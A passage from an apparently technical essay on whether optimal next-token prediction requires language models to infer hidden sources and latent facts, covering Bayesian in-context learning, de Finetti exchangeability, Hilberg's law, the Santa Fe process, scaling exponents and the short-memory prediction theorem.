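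Even so, the classes correspond to real differences in the source. Shalizi considers a physical system whose complete microscopic state nobody can observe. Each causal state of the observations corresponds to a set of these microscopic states. Moving the whole system from one set to another would change the distribution of later observations, but moving it within a set would not. (Pushing a barometer's needle changes only a small part of the complete state.) So if an optimal predictor of a text needs a thousand causal states, the source must have at least a thousand possible conditions that lead to different distributions of later text. The predictor must track those differences, but it may do so without representing the storms or the keeper that cause them.

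## Inferring the hidden source of a document

Many of the things an optimal predictor has to track stay the same throughout a document, such as its language, topic and author, or the task the writer is carrying out. The predictor starts without this information, but every word provides some evidence about it. One can combine these things into a single latent variable, the document's source, and model a collection of text as a mixture in which each document comes from one randomly chosen source.

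### Averaging over sources

Let $P(s)$ be the share of documents that come from source $s$, known as the prior. The ideal prediction is an average of what each source would write next:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_s P(s \mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, s) \qquad P(s \mid x_{1:t}) \propto P(s)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid s)$$

The weight $P(s \mid x_{1:t})$ is the posterior probability of the source $s$ given the text so far. It is a belief state about a hidden state, the source, which never changes.

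Suppose a document is equally likely to have been written by either of two authors. The first writes "colour" with probability 0.9 and "color" otherwise, and the second writes "colour" with probability 0.1. Before the word has appeared, the ideal prediction for "colour" is 0.5. After one "colour", the posterior for the first author is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the next prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second "colour", the prediction rises to 0.89. If the second occurrence is "color" instead, the prediction returns to 0.5.

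The expected losses, in bits, compare with those of two other predictors like this:

| Occurrence of the word | Told the author | Infers the author | Always predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.47 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Total for the first hundred | 46.9 | 47.9 | 100 |

Over a whole text $X$ from source $S$, the ideal predictor has an expected loss of $H(X)$, and one that knows the source from the start has a loss of $H(X \mid S)$. The difference is

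$$H(X) - H(X \mid S) = I(S; X) \le H(S)$$

The mutual information between source and text is the total loss a predictor would save if it were told the source in advance. With two equally likely authors, this is at most one bit, however long the document is. Inferring the author from the text instead of ignoring authorship saves far more, 52.1 bits over a hundred occurrences, and the saving grows with further occurrences.

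This supports premise 3, which requires that ignorance of latent facts increase the loss. Real authors rarely differ this much over one word, but they differ over many words, so a model that never inferred the author would have a higher loss throughout the document.

### Recognising a task from examples

After the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggest that the model is inferring the prompt's hidden source.

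In Xie and colleagues' theory, a hidden Markov model generates each training document, and a randomly chosen "concept" sets the model's transition probabilities. One concept might be the short biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The examples in a prompt all share a concept, but the prompt is an unusual document, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues ask whether an ideal predictor of the training documents would still recognise the concept.

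Each example gives evidence for the true concept $\theta^*$ over another concept $\theta$, but the unnatural joins between examples can be misleading. The theorem requires that, for every wrong concept, the evidence outweighs the largest possible error:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side sums, over the $k$ tokens of an example, the KL divergence between the predictions of the true concept and those of the wrong one. The right side bounds the errors from starting each example afresh and from the separator. If an example provides 3 nats of evidence and these errors total at most 1 nat, the odds in favour of the true concept typically grow by a factor of at least $e^2$, or about 7, with each example.

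The theorem also assumes that the true concept occurs in the training data, that the separator isn't much more typical of some concepts than others, that examples start roughly as text after a separator does, and that the true concept allows every transition between hidden states. Then, as the number of examples grows, the predictor's most likely answer becomes the correct one. If some concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, the bound on the extra error still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$ as the example length $k$ grows.

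The theory describes an ideal predictor, so Xie and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial dataset with five concepts and about ten million tokens. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, were more accurate when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. Examples didn't help networks trained on a single concept or on random transitions. Networks trained on the five concepts failed on prompts from new ones, as expected of a Bayesian predictor whose prior gives those new concepts no probability. This looks like a weakness of the theory if real models can handle new tasks by combining familiar parts. In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) argue that the account falls short for compositional tasks.

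Loss on ordinary documents hardly measures how a network handles unusual ones, which is a problem for any argument that infers a particular ability from low loss. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, for example, the largest transformer had a loss of 1.33 on new documents and answered 85 per cent of the prompts correctly, while an LSTM had a slightly higher loss, 1.35, but answered 96 per cent correctly.

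### Predicted loss curves

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing networks only on the kind of text they trained on. It studies non-ergodic sources, for which the statistics of a single sequence needn't match those of the whole collection. Two authors who spell "colour" differently form such a source, because no amount of one author's writing shows how the other spells it.

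If the statistics of a process don't change over time, extra context never raises an ideal predictor's expected loss and usually lowers it. Riechers and colleagues call this fall in loss along a sequence "in-context learning", and say it is mathematically inevitable for a network that minimises its training loss. This is true, but their definition is much broader than learning a task from examples. More informatively, they calculate exactly how fast the loss should fall for particular sources, and show that the loss curves of trained transformers converge to the calculated ones.

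In one experiment, half the sequences mention a Mr. Wonka and half a Mr. Dursley, scattered among filler words. The first name to appear identifies the kind of sequence. During training, the networks suddenly learned to use this information. Researchers associate such jumps with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A recurrent network can't have induction heads, yet the one that Riechers and colleagues trained also improved suddenly and reached almost the same loss at every position. The loss curve shows that both networks used the earlier name, but not how they used it, which is what premise 4 is about.

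In another experiment, each sequence came from flipping one coin, chosen from a set with evenly spaced biases. When the coin was fair, the loss at first went up, as the theory predicted, because the first flip, whichever way it lands, makes coins biased that way look more likely. With very many coins in the set, the average extra loss after $\ell$ flips is close to $1/(2\ell)$ nats, which is 0.05 after ten flips and 0.005 after a hundred. These extra losses add up to roughly half the logarithm of the number of flips. So when the source can lie anywhere in a continuous range, the mutual information between source and text grows without limit as the text gets longer.

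The match also holds for more complicated sources. In experiments in *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026), each token stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently of each other. The assignment of tokens to pairs differed in every sequence, so a predictor had to work out which tokens shared a symbol. After 1,024 tokens, an ideal predictor loses 0.038 bits per token more than one that knows the source. By the same measure, a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs loses 0.124 bits. Two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits, so they seem to have gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040 bits.

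Feder and Urbanke also tested transformers on sources unlike any in training. The transformers had learned a fixed assignment of tokens to pairs, which the test scrambled. A Bayesian predictor that keeps using the old assignment should lose about 2.24 bits per token indefinitely, and the transformers lost 2.31. But Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss doesn't establish that the network computes a posterior.

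### Counts and causes

The coin shows why they are right to be careful. If every bias $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then after $k$ heads in $n$ flips the probability of another head is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After seven heads in ten flips, the predicted probability of heads is 8/12, or about 0.67. This probability is an average over every possible bias, but computing it takes only two counters and a division. A network could therefore make perfect Bayesian predictions without representing the coin's bias. This is probably the main objection to treating results like those above as evidence of world models.

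The same predictions can be right even when there is no bias to represent. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour. After $k$ reds in $n$ draws, $k+1$ of the $n+2$ balls are red. The record of draws has the same distribution as the record of coin flips, although no bias was fixed in advance.

The urn illustrates a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one made by choosing a source at random and then drawing each item from it independently. The predictions are the same whether or not such a source exists. *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes language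 models in terms of beliefs about future observations, without latent parameters.

But the counts $k$ and $n$ contain everything the flips reveal about the bias, so together with the prior they determine the whole posterior. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, prove more generally that, for exchangeable data, any vector from which a perfect predictor computes its predictions must be a sufficient statistic, and so determines the posterior. They trained small transformers on numbers drawn from bell curves with unknown mean and spread, and a linear probe could recover the sufficient statistics from the last vector. After ten numbers, a probe could recover the tenth exactly but not the other nine, so the network seems to have summarised the list rather than stored it.

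Whether a count qualifies as a representation of the cause depends, I'd say, on how much else the cause affects.

Suppose the two authors also differ over "lorry" and "truck", with the same probabilities. After a single "colour", the ideal prediction for "lorry" is 0.82, even if neither word has appeared yet. A predictor with a separate counter for each word would still give 0.5. The smallest sufficient statistic is now one number, the British choices minus the American ones, and it affects the prediction of every word on which the authors differ. Although this number is still a tally, it counts evidence about the author, and it seems reasonable to call it a representation of who is writing, as far as the text reveals it. The coin's bias affects only one kind of prediction, so the coin example gives no comparable reason to distinguish representing the bias from keeping a count.

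Feder and Urbanke ran a similar test. They looked at predictions made just after a token had appeared for the first time, when the sequence had not yet shown what tends to follow it. In one family of sources, what follows other tokens helps predict what follows the new one, and a transformer did 0.79 bits better than a uniform guess. In another family it doesn't help, and the transformer guessed almost uniformly. In a harder version of the first family, a predictor that used only token frequencies did 0.21 bits worse than the ideal predictor, while the transformer did about 0.01 bits worse.

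A tally of spellings would still fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard for a "learned" world model, because a linear map could compute it directly from the words. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) reports that linear probes can recover a document's mixture of topics from GPT-2 and Llama 2, but topics have the same problem, since word counts alone reveal a lot about them. The hidden pairs are a better candidate because working out which tokens belong together takes more than addition, but Feder and Urbanke measured only predictions in that case. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that transformers' internal vectors carry posterior weights over the tasks the models memorised in training.

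### Do language models update like this?

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for most natural text, so researchers can't tell Bayesian computation from a learned heuristic. Tests on full-sized language models therefore tend to use coin flips, where the true posterior can be calculated.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which exchangeable predictions must have:

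$$P(x_{n+1} = z \mid x_{1:n}) = P(x_{n+k} = z \mid x_{1:n}) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 1$$

If a model generates further flips and adds them to the list, its prediction shouldn't change on average, because those flips give it no new information. The counting rule meets this condition. After seven heads in ten flips, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. A generated head would raise this to 9/13 and a generated tail would lower it to 8/13, so the average, weighted by the probability of each, is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3.

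Falck and colleagues gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-4 a sequence of fifty coin flips and let them continue it. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, they fell outside it more often. Most of the models tested clearly failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve or short descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

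That is too strong a conclusion about predicting text. By the chain rule, a language model always defines one consistent distribution over whole texts, and failing the test shows only that it doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable. An ideal predictor of the internet might not either, since someone may have made up a list of flips found online, or the list may give way to other text. Falck and colleagues recognise part of this problem. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of drifting off the task at each step, it will do so in 22 per cent of 25-flip continuations and 63 per cent of 100-flip ones. They also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than GPT-3 on coins because they were further trained to follow instructions. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) attributes the failure to positional encodings, which mark each token's position and make a transformer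 sensitive to order.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. All the models tested initially gave heads too high a probability. Those without instruction training put it at roughly 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias, which an ideal predictor would surely have used. But once the prompt included actual flips, the models' predictions changed much as Bayes' rule requires. When the coin's bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through a sequence, a Bayesian rule that gradually discounts older flips fit the predictions best. Discounting is a mistake if the bias never changes, but it makes sense for a predictor trained on text that often changes subject.

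*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with the counting rule. The smaller models' predictions were often too close to 0.5, and the larger models' were often too close to 0 or 1. In a second task, the models saw a viewer's film ratings and had to identify which of four types of viewer it was, then predict the viewer's rating for another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predicted ratings, which is odd because an ideal predictor would infer the source only in order to predict. However, all seven models were instruction-trained and answered multiple-choice questions, so this result may have little to do with how they predict ordinary text.

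## Hilberg's law and the facts stored in language

Revealing a text's hidden source to a predictor saves at most one bit when there are two possible authors, and an amount that grows only logarithmically with the text's length when the source is a coin of unknown bias. In human text, by contrast, the information a passage provides about what comes next appears to grow faster, as a power of the passage's length. Researchers call this Hilberg's law. It is probably the best quantitative evidence that text depends on an open-ended supply of latent facts, though those facts may not be very interesting.

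### Shannon's guesses on a new scale

In Shannon's 1951 experiment, people became less uncertain about the next letter as they saw more of the text, and Shannon thought the improvement levelled off after about a hundred letters. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the data with logarithmic scales on both axes. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2018), a dozen points fell on a roughly straight line, and Hilberg conjectured that the total entropy of $n$ letters grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

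If so, a reader with four times as much context would be half as uncertain about the next letter, and one with enough context could predict text almost perfectly. Dębowski considers this unrealistic, though he adds that he may be wrong. The modern form of the law allows for an entropy rate $h$ above zero:

$$H(n) \approx hn + A n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

The predictive information between two adjacent blocks of length $C$ is the entropy of each block on its own, minus the entropy of the two together:

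$$I(C) = 2H(C) - H(2C) \approx (2 - 2^{\beta})\,A\,C^{\beta}$$

The terms in $h$ cancel, so researchers can test the law without knowing the entropy rate.

Werner Ebeling and colleagues estimated these quantities by counting strings of up to 30 characters in English and German. Dębowski's *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* gives their fit as $h$ = 0.4 bits, $A$ = 3.1 bits and $\beta$ of about 1/2, so 30 characters provide about 10 bits of information about the next 30. (For classical music, $\beta$ was about 1/4.) Counting doesn't work for much longer strings, because estimating an entropy of $H$ bits this way takes a sample of about $2^H$ characters. By Ebeling's fit, that is half a billion characters for strings of 30 and more than $10^{21}$ for strings of 100.

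### Bounded, logarithmic and power-law growth

*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2008) connects the growth of predictive information to how much there is to learn about a source.

The predictive information stays bounded if the source repeats itself or if only the recent past matters. In a hidden Markov model with $k$ states, the past can influence the future only through the hidden state at the boundary between them, so the predictive information is at most $\log_2 k$ bits. The zero-one-random process has three states, so its predictive information never exceeds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

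If the source has $K$ unknown parameters that never change, the predictive information grows as $\frac{K}{2}\log_2 n$. Doubling the length of the text then adds half a bit for a coin of unknown bias and 50 bits for a source with a hundred parameters.

Under a power law with $\beta$ = 0.6, doubling the length multiplies the predictive information by about 1.5. No model with a fixed number of states or parameters can capture that growth indefinitely. Bialek and colleagues associate this kind of growth with sources in which there is always more detail to learn, and their *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* (2018) suggests that language is one. Spelling helps a reader predict the next letters of a long word, grammar connects words, and the unity of a whole text helps someone who has read the first few pages predict what the last few will be about.

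If Hilberg's law holds at every length, human text has infinite excess entropy and no finite-state model could generate it. But researchers can only test the law up to some finite length, and Bialek and colleagues show that a source with a large but finite number of parameters can have more predictive information than a power-law source until the text is very long. Measurements that fit the law therefore can't prove that the growth never stops, though they can show that any finite model would have to be enormous.

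### A source made of facts

While visiting the Santa Fe Institute, Dębowski found a very simple source that obeys the law, and he called it the Santa Fe process. Each token names a fact and states its value:

$$X_t = (K_t, Z_{K_t})$$

The values $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$, which Dębowski calls the knowledge, are an endless list of fair coin flips, fixed before the text begins. The numbers $K_t$, which he calls the narration, determine which fact comes up at each point. The text can repeat a fact but never contradict it, as in "fact 3 is true, fact 1 is false, fact 3 is true, fact 12 is false".

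Suppose the narration chooses each fact independently, with probabilities that follow Zipf's law:

$$P(K_t = k) = \frac{k^{-\alpha}}{\zeta(\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

where $\zeta(\alpha)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In $n$ tokens, the expected number of mentions of fact $k$ is $n k^{-\alpha}/\zeta(\alpha)$, which is more than one if $k$ is below $(n/\zeta(\alpha))^{1/\alpha}$. Nearly all the facts well below this limit will have come up, and most of those well above it won't have. The number of different facts in the text, $V(n)$, therefore grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$.

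The value of a new fact costs one bit to predict, and the value of an old one costs nothing. Two adjacent blocks share one bit of information for each fact that both mention. On average there are $2V(n) - V(2n)$ such facts, so the predictive information is

$$I(n) = (2 - 2^{\beta})\,V(n), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ = 2, for example, a block of 10,000 tokens mentions about 138 different facts, and the next block mentions about 81 of them again. For blocks of a million tokens, the figures are about 1,382 and 810.

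*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) generalises the law to blocks of unequal lengths $n$ and $m$, with predictive information proportional to $n^\beta + m^\beta - (n+m)^\beta$. As the second block gets longer, this expression approaches $n^\beta$. In the example, each of the 138 facts eventually comes up again, so the first 10,000 tokens provide 138 bits of information about all future tokens.

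Real facts, such as those about culture or geography, can change. Dębowski describes a version of the process in which each fact occasionally flips. Its predictive information grows at the same rate, provided that rare facts change very seldom compared with how often the text mentions them.

### The theorem on facts and words

Dębowski also proved, roughly, that if a text of $n$ characters repeatedly describes $n^\beta$ independent facts, it must contain at least about $n^\beta/\log n$ different words.

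The theorem makes these assumptions about the source:

- Its statistics don't change over time, and it uses a finite alphabet.
- Behind each text is an endless list of independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false. A fixed method can infer any of them from a long enough stretch of the text, wherever the reader starts.
- The probability of any particular continuation falls at least exponentially with its length, whatever came before.

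A fact counts as described if the method gets it right with a probability above some fixed threshold greater than one half. A grammar shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with symbols, and a "word" is a string that gets its own symbol in the shortest grammar for the text. In the tongue-twister about how much wood a woodchuck would chuck, such strings include "wood", "chuck" and the "ould" of "would" and "could". In longer texts they often correspond to real words or set phrases. The conclusion holds up to a constant factor and for arbitrarily long texts, but perhaps not at every length.

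The proof uses predictive information, which is the information that the two halves of a text share. If both halves depend on the same facts, they share information, and a compact grammar has to put it into repeated strings. The third assumption limits the length of repeated strings to the order of $\log n$, so holding $n^\beta$ bits takes at least about $n^\beta/\log n$ of them. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) gives a version that doesn't use the shortest grammar and instead counts the word-like strings found by prediction by partial matching (PPM), a standard compression algorithm.

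The converse of the theorem is false, because a text can have a large vocabulary without describing many facts. A monkey that hits letter keys and the space bar at random produces "words" whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and its vocabulary keeps growing. But its keystrokes are independent, so the first half of its text provides no information about the second.

Dębowski reports that some people call the result a tautology because facts and words are the same thing. He answers that words stand for objects, while facts are propositions, which usually take several words to state. That seems right, but he leaves open which facts in real texts would correspond to the coin flips.

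### From word frequencies to scaling laws

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, uses the same ideas to explain why a language model's loss above the entropy rate falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, with exponent $\gamma_T$, and as a power of the number of parameters, with exponent $\gamma_N$. His derivation has three steps.

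The first goes from Zipf's law to Heaps' law, according to which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. It extends the argument that gave $V(n)$ above to sources whose tokens aren't independent, as long as words don't recur too readily. Real vocabularies fit this prediction only roughly. Zipf exponents for text are close to 1, which would give $\beta$ close to 1, but vocabularies in texts of about a million words grow with an exponent of about 0.8.

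The second step, from Heaps' law to Hilberg's, assumes that the text can be decoded into a Santa Fe process, so that each new item brings some information that nothing earlier could have supplied. Heaps' law alone does not imply Hilberg's. The typing monkey's text obeys the first two laws but not Hilberg's, because its words carry no lasting information.

In the last step, Hilberg's law limits how fast the loss can fall. This is easiest to see in the Santa Fe process. With $\alpha$ = 2, about one token in 145 mentions a new fact after 10,000 tokens of training, so the model loses about 0.007 bits per token more than one that knows every fact. After a million tokens, it loses a tenth of that. Similarly, a model with room for only the 1,000 most common facts loses about 0.0006 bits per token on the rest, however much data it sees. (The least common fact it stores accounts for only a thousandth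 as much.) In general,

$$\gamma_T = 1 - \beta, \qquad \gamma_N = \frac{1 - \beta}{\beta}$$

The quanta model of scaling, discussed later, uses the same process.

With $\beta$ = 0.8, the exponents should be 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters, so doubling the data should remove 13 per cent of the avoidable loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, which means doubling the data removes only 6 per cent. They also found a larger exponent for data than for parameters, the reverse of the prediction, though later experiments found the predicted order.

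Dębowski notes that the value of 0.8 comes from much smaller collections of text than Kaplan's, and that measured exponents vary widely between studies. His theorem also gives only upper limits on the exponents for sources in general, and Kaplan's values are within them. The mismatch therefore doesn't refute the derivation, but this is partly because the derivation predicts so little. It explains why the loss shouldn't fall faster than a certain power of the amount of data, but not why real networks learn more slowly than that.

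### Measuring the exponent

Early measurements estimated the mutual information between two adjacent passages as the space saved by compressing them together rather than separately. Lempel–Ziv compression, the family that gzip belongs to, gave exponents of 0.94 to 0.95, which are probably too high. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) points out that Lempel–Ziv estimates look roughly like a power law even for sources with a fixed number of parameters, where the true growth is logarithmic. Another code, which did distinguish logarithmic growth from a power law, still gave a power law for natural language.

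With PPM, the estimate is about 0.8. It is quite stable in collections of up to billions of words and hardly differs between languages, whether they use alphabets or ideographs. But it measures how quickly PPM's predictions improve as it processes more text, and PPM uses only a short context for each prediction. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) therefore interprets the entropy rate as how hard text is to predict, and $\beta$ as how hard it is to learn to predict.

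Language models allow a more direct test, which measures the difference in a model's loss on a passage with and without the text before it. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) ran this test on old books and Wikipedia, mainly with Llama 3.1 405B. The difference grew as a power law over thousands of tokens, with exponents between about 0.57 and 0.76, depending on the model, text and method.

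They also warn against a common substitute, the mutual information between two single tokens a certain distance apart. If a source picks one token at random and repeats it forever, tokens a million places apart are perfectly correlated, but a long block provides no more information about what follows than a single token does.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss falls as the context gets longer, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though more slowly than Hilberg's square root would suggest. On poetry, it seemed to reach a plateau. A model they trained themselves learned to use nearby text quickly and distant text much more gradually.

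A long context might help only because it identifies the document's topic more and more precisely, as in the inference of hidden sources. Scheibner and colleagues consider this possibility, but note that the text without a plateau would then need to have less than half a bit of entropy per character once the topic was known. Knowing the topic seems unlikely to make the words that predictable.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements, made with two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 3.5 models on 500 long books and 500 long scientific documents, using blocks from 64 bytes to about 100 kilobytes. Depending on the model, $\beta$ was 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. Each doubling of the context reduced the loss, typically by about four fifths as much as the previous one.

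| Method | Length of text | β |
|---|---|---|
| Human guessing (Shannon's data, refitted by Hilberg) | Up to 100 letters | About 0.5 |
| Counting strings (Ebeling) | Up to 30 characters | About 0.5 |
| Lempel–Ziv compression | Long texts | 0.94–0.95 |
| PPM compression | Up to billions of words | About 0.8 |
| Language models (Chen and colleagues) | Thousands of tokens | 0.57–0.76 |
| Language models, books (Lufkin and colleagues) | Up to about 100 kilobytes | 0.60–0.66 |
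| Language models, scientific documents (Lufkin and colleagues) | Up to about 100 kilobytes | 0.56–0.63 |

Lufkin and colleagues then tested whether the information is organised the same way at every scale. If it is, making both blocks $\lambda$ times as long should multiply their mutual information by $\lambda^\beta$, even if one block is much longer than the other. The results closely matched this prediction for preceding blocks of 8 to 64 kilobytes and following blocks between an eighth and four times as long. No single power law fitted computer code or proofs in the formal language Lean. In code, the benefit of doubling the context stayed flat up to about a kilobyte, and in Lean it peaked at a few hundred bytes before declining.

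The language model's own errors can distort all of these estimates. The measured gain equals the true mutual information, plus the model's KL divergence from the true distribution when it has no context, minus its KL divergence when it does. A model that predicts badly without context therefore makes the gain look too large, and one that uses distant text badly makes it look too small. Chen and colleagues think their exponents are probably underestimates. The models may also have trained on some of the books, in which case more context could help them recognise a text they have memorised.

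To check their figures, Lufkin and colleagues used one of the Qwen models to estimate a lower bound on the true predictive information. For books, the bound was 101 bits for 1-kilobyte blocks, 600 bits for 16-kilobyte blocks and 1,282 bits for 64-kilobyte blocks. Taken at face value, the last figure means that a hidden Markov model of these books would need at least $2^{1282}$ states, or about $10^{386}$. But 1,282 bits spread over the 64 kilobytes that follow is only about 0.02 bits per byte.

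From 1 to 64 kilobytes, the bound grows with an exponent of 0.61, close to the direct estimates, but the exponent falls from 0.64 in the first part of that range to 0.55 in the rest. The bound may get looser for longer blocks, or the growth may really slow down. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds that some measures of entropy fit a power of the logarithm of the length, which grows more slowly than any power of the length. That growth would still be unbounded and so rule out finite-state models, but it wouldn't follow Hilberg's law.

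### What a lookup table could do

A lookup table that lists the facts that have come up so far, with their values, can predict the Santa Fe process as well as any predictor can. When the narration names fact 17, the table has its value if the fact has come up before. If it hasn't, every predictor has to guess, because the facts are independent coin flips and there are no relations between them to learn. In a transformer, an induction head could do the same lookup. Dębowski points out that a large memory doesn't require a complex structure.

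The theorem counts only facts that can't be worked out from other facts. Suppose a text states that Anna is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carl. A predictor that can compare ages can infer that Anna is older than Carl, but this isn't another independent fact, so the theorem doesn't count it.

More generally, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down can contribute at most 1,000 bits to the predictive information, even if it improves every prediction in an endless text. In the "colour" example, the author's identity can contribute at most one bit. So for an ideal predictor, no finite set of rules could produce power-law growth. The growth has to come from an endless supply of particular facts, and $\beta$ shows almost nothing about how much the rules improve prediction.

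The particulars might not be about the world. Dębowski observes that Hilberg's law could arise simply because the shapes of words are arbitrary. The first time a novel mentions Raskolnikov, the name takes many bits to predict, and after that it takes far fewer. A predictor can use fewer bits by remembering the spelling, without knowing anything about the character. Dębowski adds that this doesn't exclude the more interesting interpretation, since a text's vocabulary and the other knowledge in it might contain similar amounts of information.

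Hilberg's law does require memory. Chen and colleagues prove that the predictive information a model can capture is limited by the size of the state in which it stores the past. To capture the predictive information in a text of length $L$, this state must grow at least as fast as $L^\beta$. A standard transformer's state grows fast enough because it stores vectors for every earlier token, but a recurrent network of fixed size eventually runs out of room. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 and Mamba, a recurrent model of about the same size, on 4,096-token passages from old books. The two models did equally well near the start of a passage, but GPT-2 did better later in it.

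Some evidence suggests that real text isn't just a list of independent facts. In a Santa Fe process whose narration chooses facts independently, shuffling the earlier statements doesn't change what they reveal about later ones. Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier part of each document into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all but the nearest chunk. The models then got less information from the earlier text, and the loss was greatest with the smallest chunks. So the order of distant passages seems to matter, as one would expect if readers have to follow how a situation develops. But the cuts ignored sentence boundaries, and the models were trained on books in their proper order, so some of the loss may only reflect how much the shuffled text differed from the training data.

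## When short contexts predict almost as well

Hilberg's law implies that a predictor needs more and more memory to use all the predictive information in a text, but not how much worse it would do if it discarded most of that information. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that for many sources it would do hardly any worse. This is probably the best formal objection to premise 3, because if a predictor that tracks nothing can nearly match the ideal one, a low loss is poor evidence that a model tracks anything.

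### The theorem and its proof

Let $I$ be the mutual information between the whole past of a text and its whole future. According to the theorem, the best predictor that uses only the last $\ell$ tokens has an average KL divergence of at most $I/\ell$ from the ideal predictor, which uses the whole past.

The short-memory predictor can do worse than the ideal one on a token only if that token carries information about text that has dropped out of the window. But the token is now in the window, where it helps with the next predictions. Since the past holds only $I$ bits of information about the future, the total extra error is limited.

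The proof makes this exact with the chain rule for mutual information. Take any block of $\ell$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_\ell$, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the window predictor's expected extra loss on $x_i$. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\varepsilon_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} I(\text{past};\,x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \;=\; I(\text{past};\,x_1,\dots,x_\ell) \;\le\; I$$

Each term in the second sum is the extra loss of a predictor that uses only the text since the start of the block. The window predictor uses all of that text plus some of the text before the block, so it can't do worse. By the chain rule, these terms add up to the information that the past gives about the block, which is at most $I$. Dividing by $\ell$ gives the bound on the average.

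If a hidden Markov model with 1,024 states produces the text, $I$ is at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, so a window of 1,000 tokens comes within 0.01 bits per token of the ideal. The predictor can look up what tends to follow the last 1,000 tokens without estimating the hidden state.

This holds no matter how long the source's dependencies last. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a source that repeats a fixed string of bits forever, so tokens any distance apart are related. If the string has 1,024 bits and every run of ten bits occurs exactly once, a table with 1,024 rows predicts the next bit perfectly from the last ten.

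The bound also depends only on $I$, not on how much an optimal predictor has to remember. Sharan and colleagues point out that the memory needed to keep everything relevant can be exponentially larger than $I$. The gap was much smaller in the harbour log, where the optimal predictor stores 0.88 bits to gain 0.17 bits.

However, the table's predictions for the repeating string still depend on the hidden state, because the last ten bits determine that state. The theorem shows that a predictor can do well without carrying an estimate of the state forward from the distant past, but the predictor may still need the information about the state in the recent text.

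### An average can hide the errors that matter

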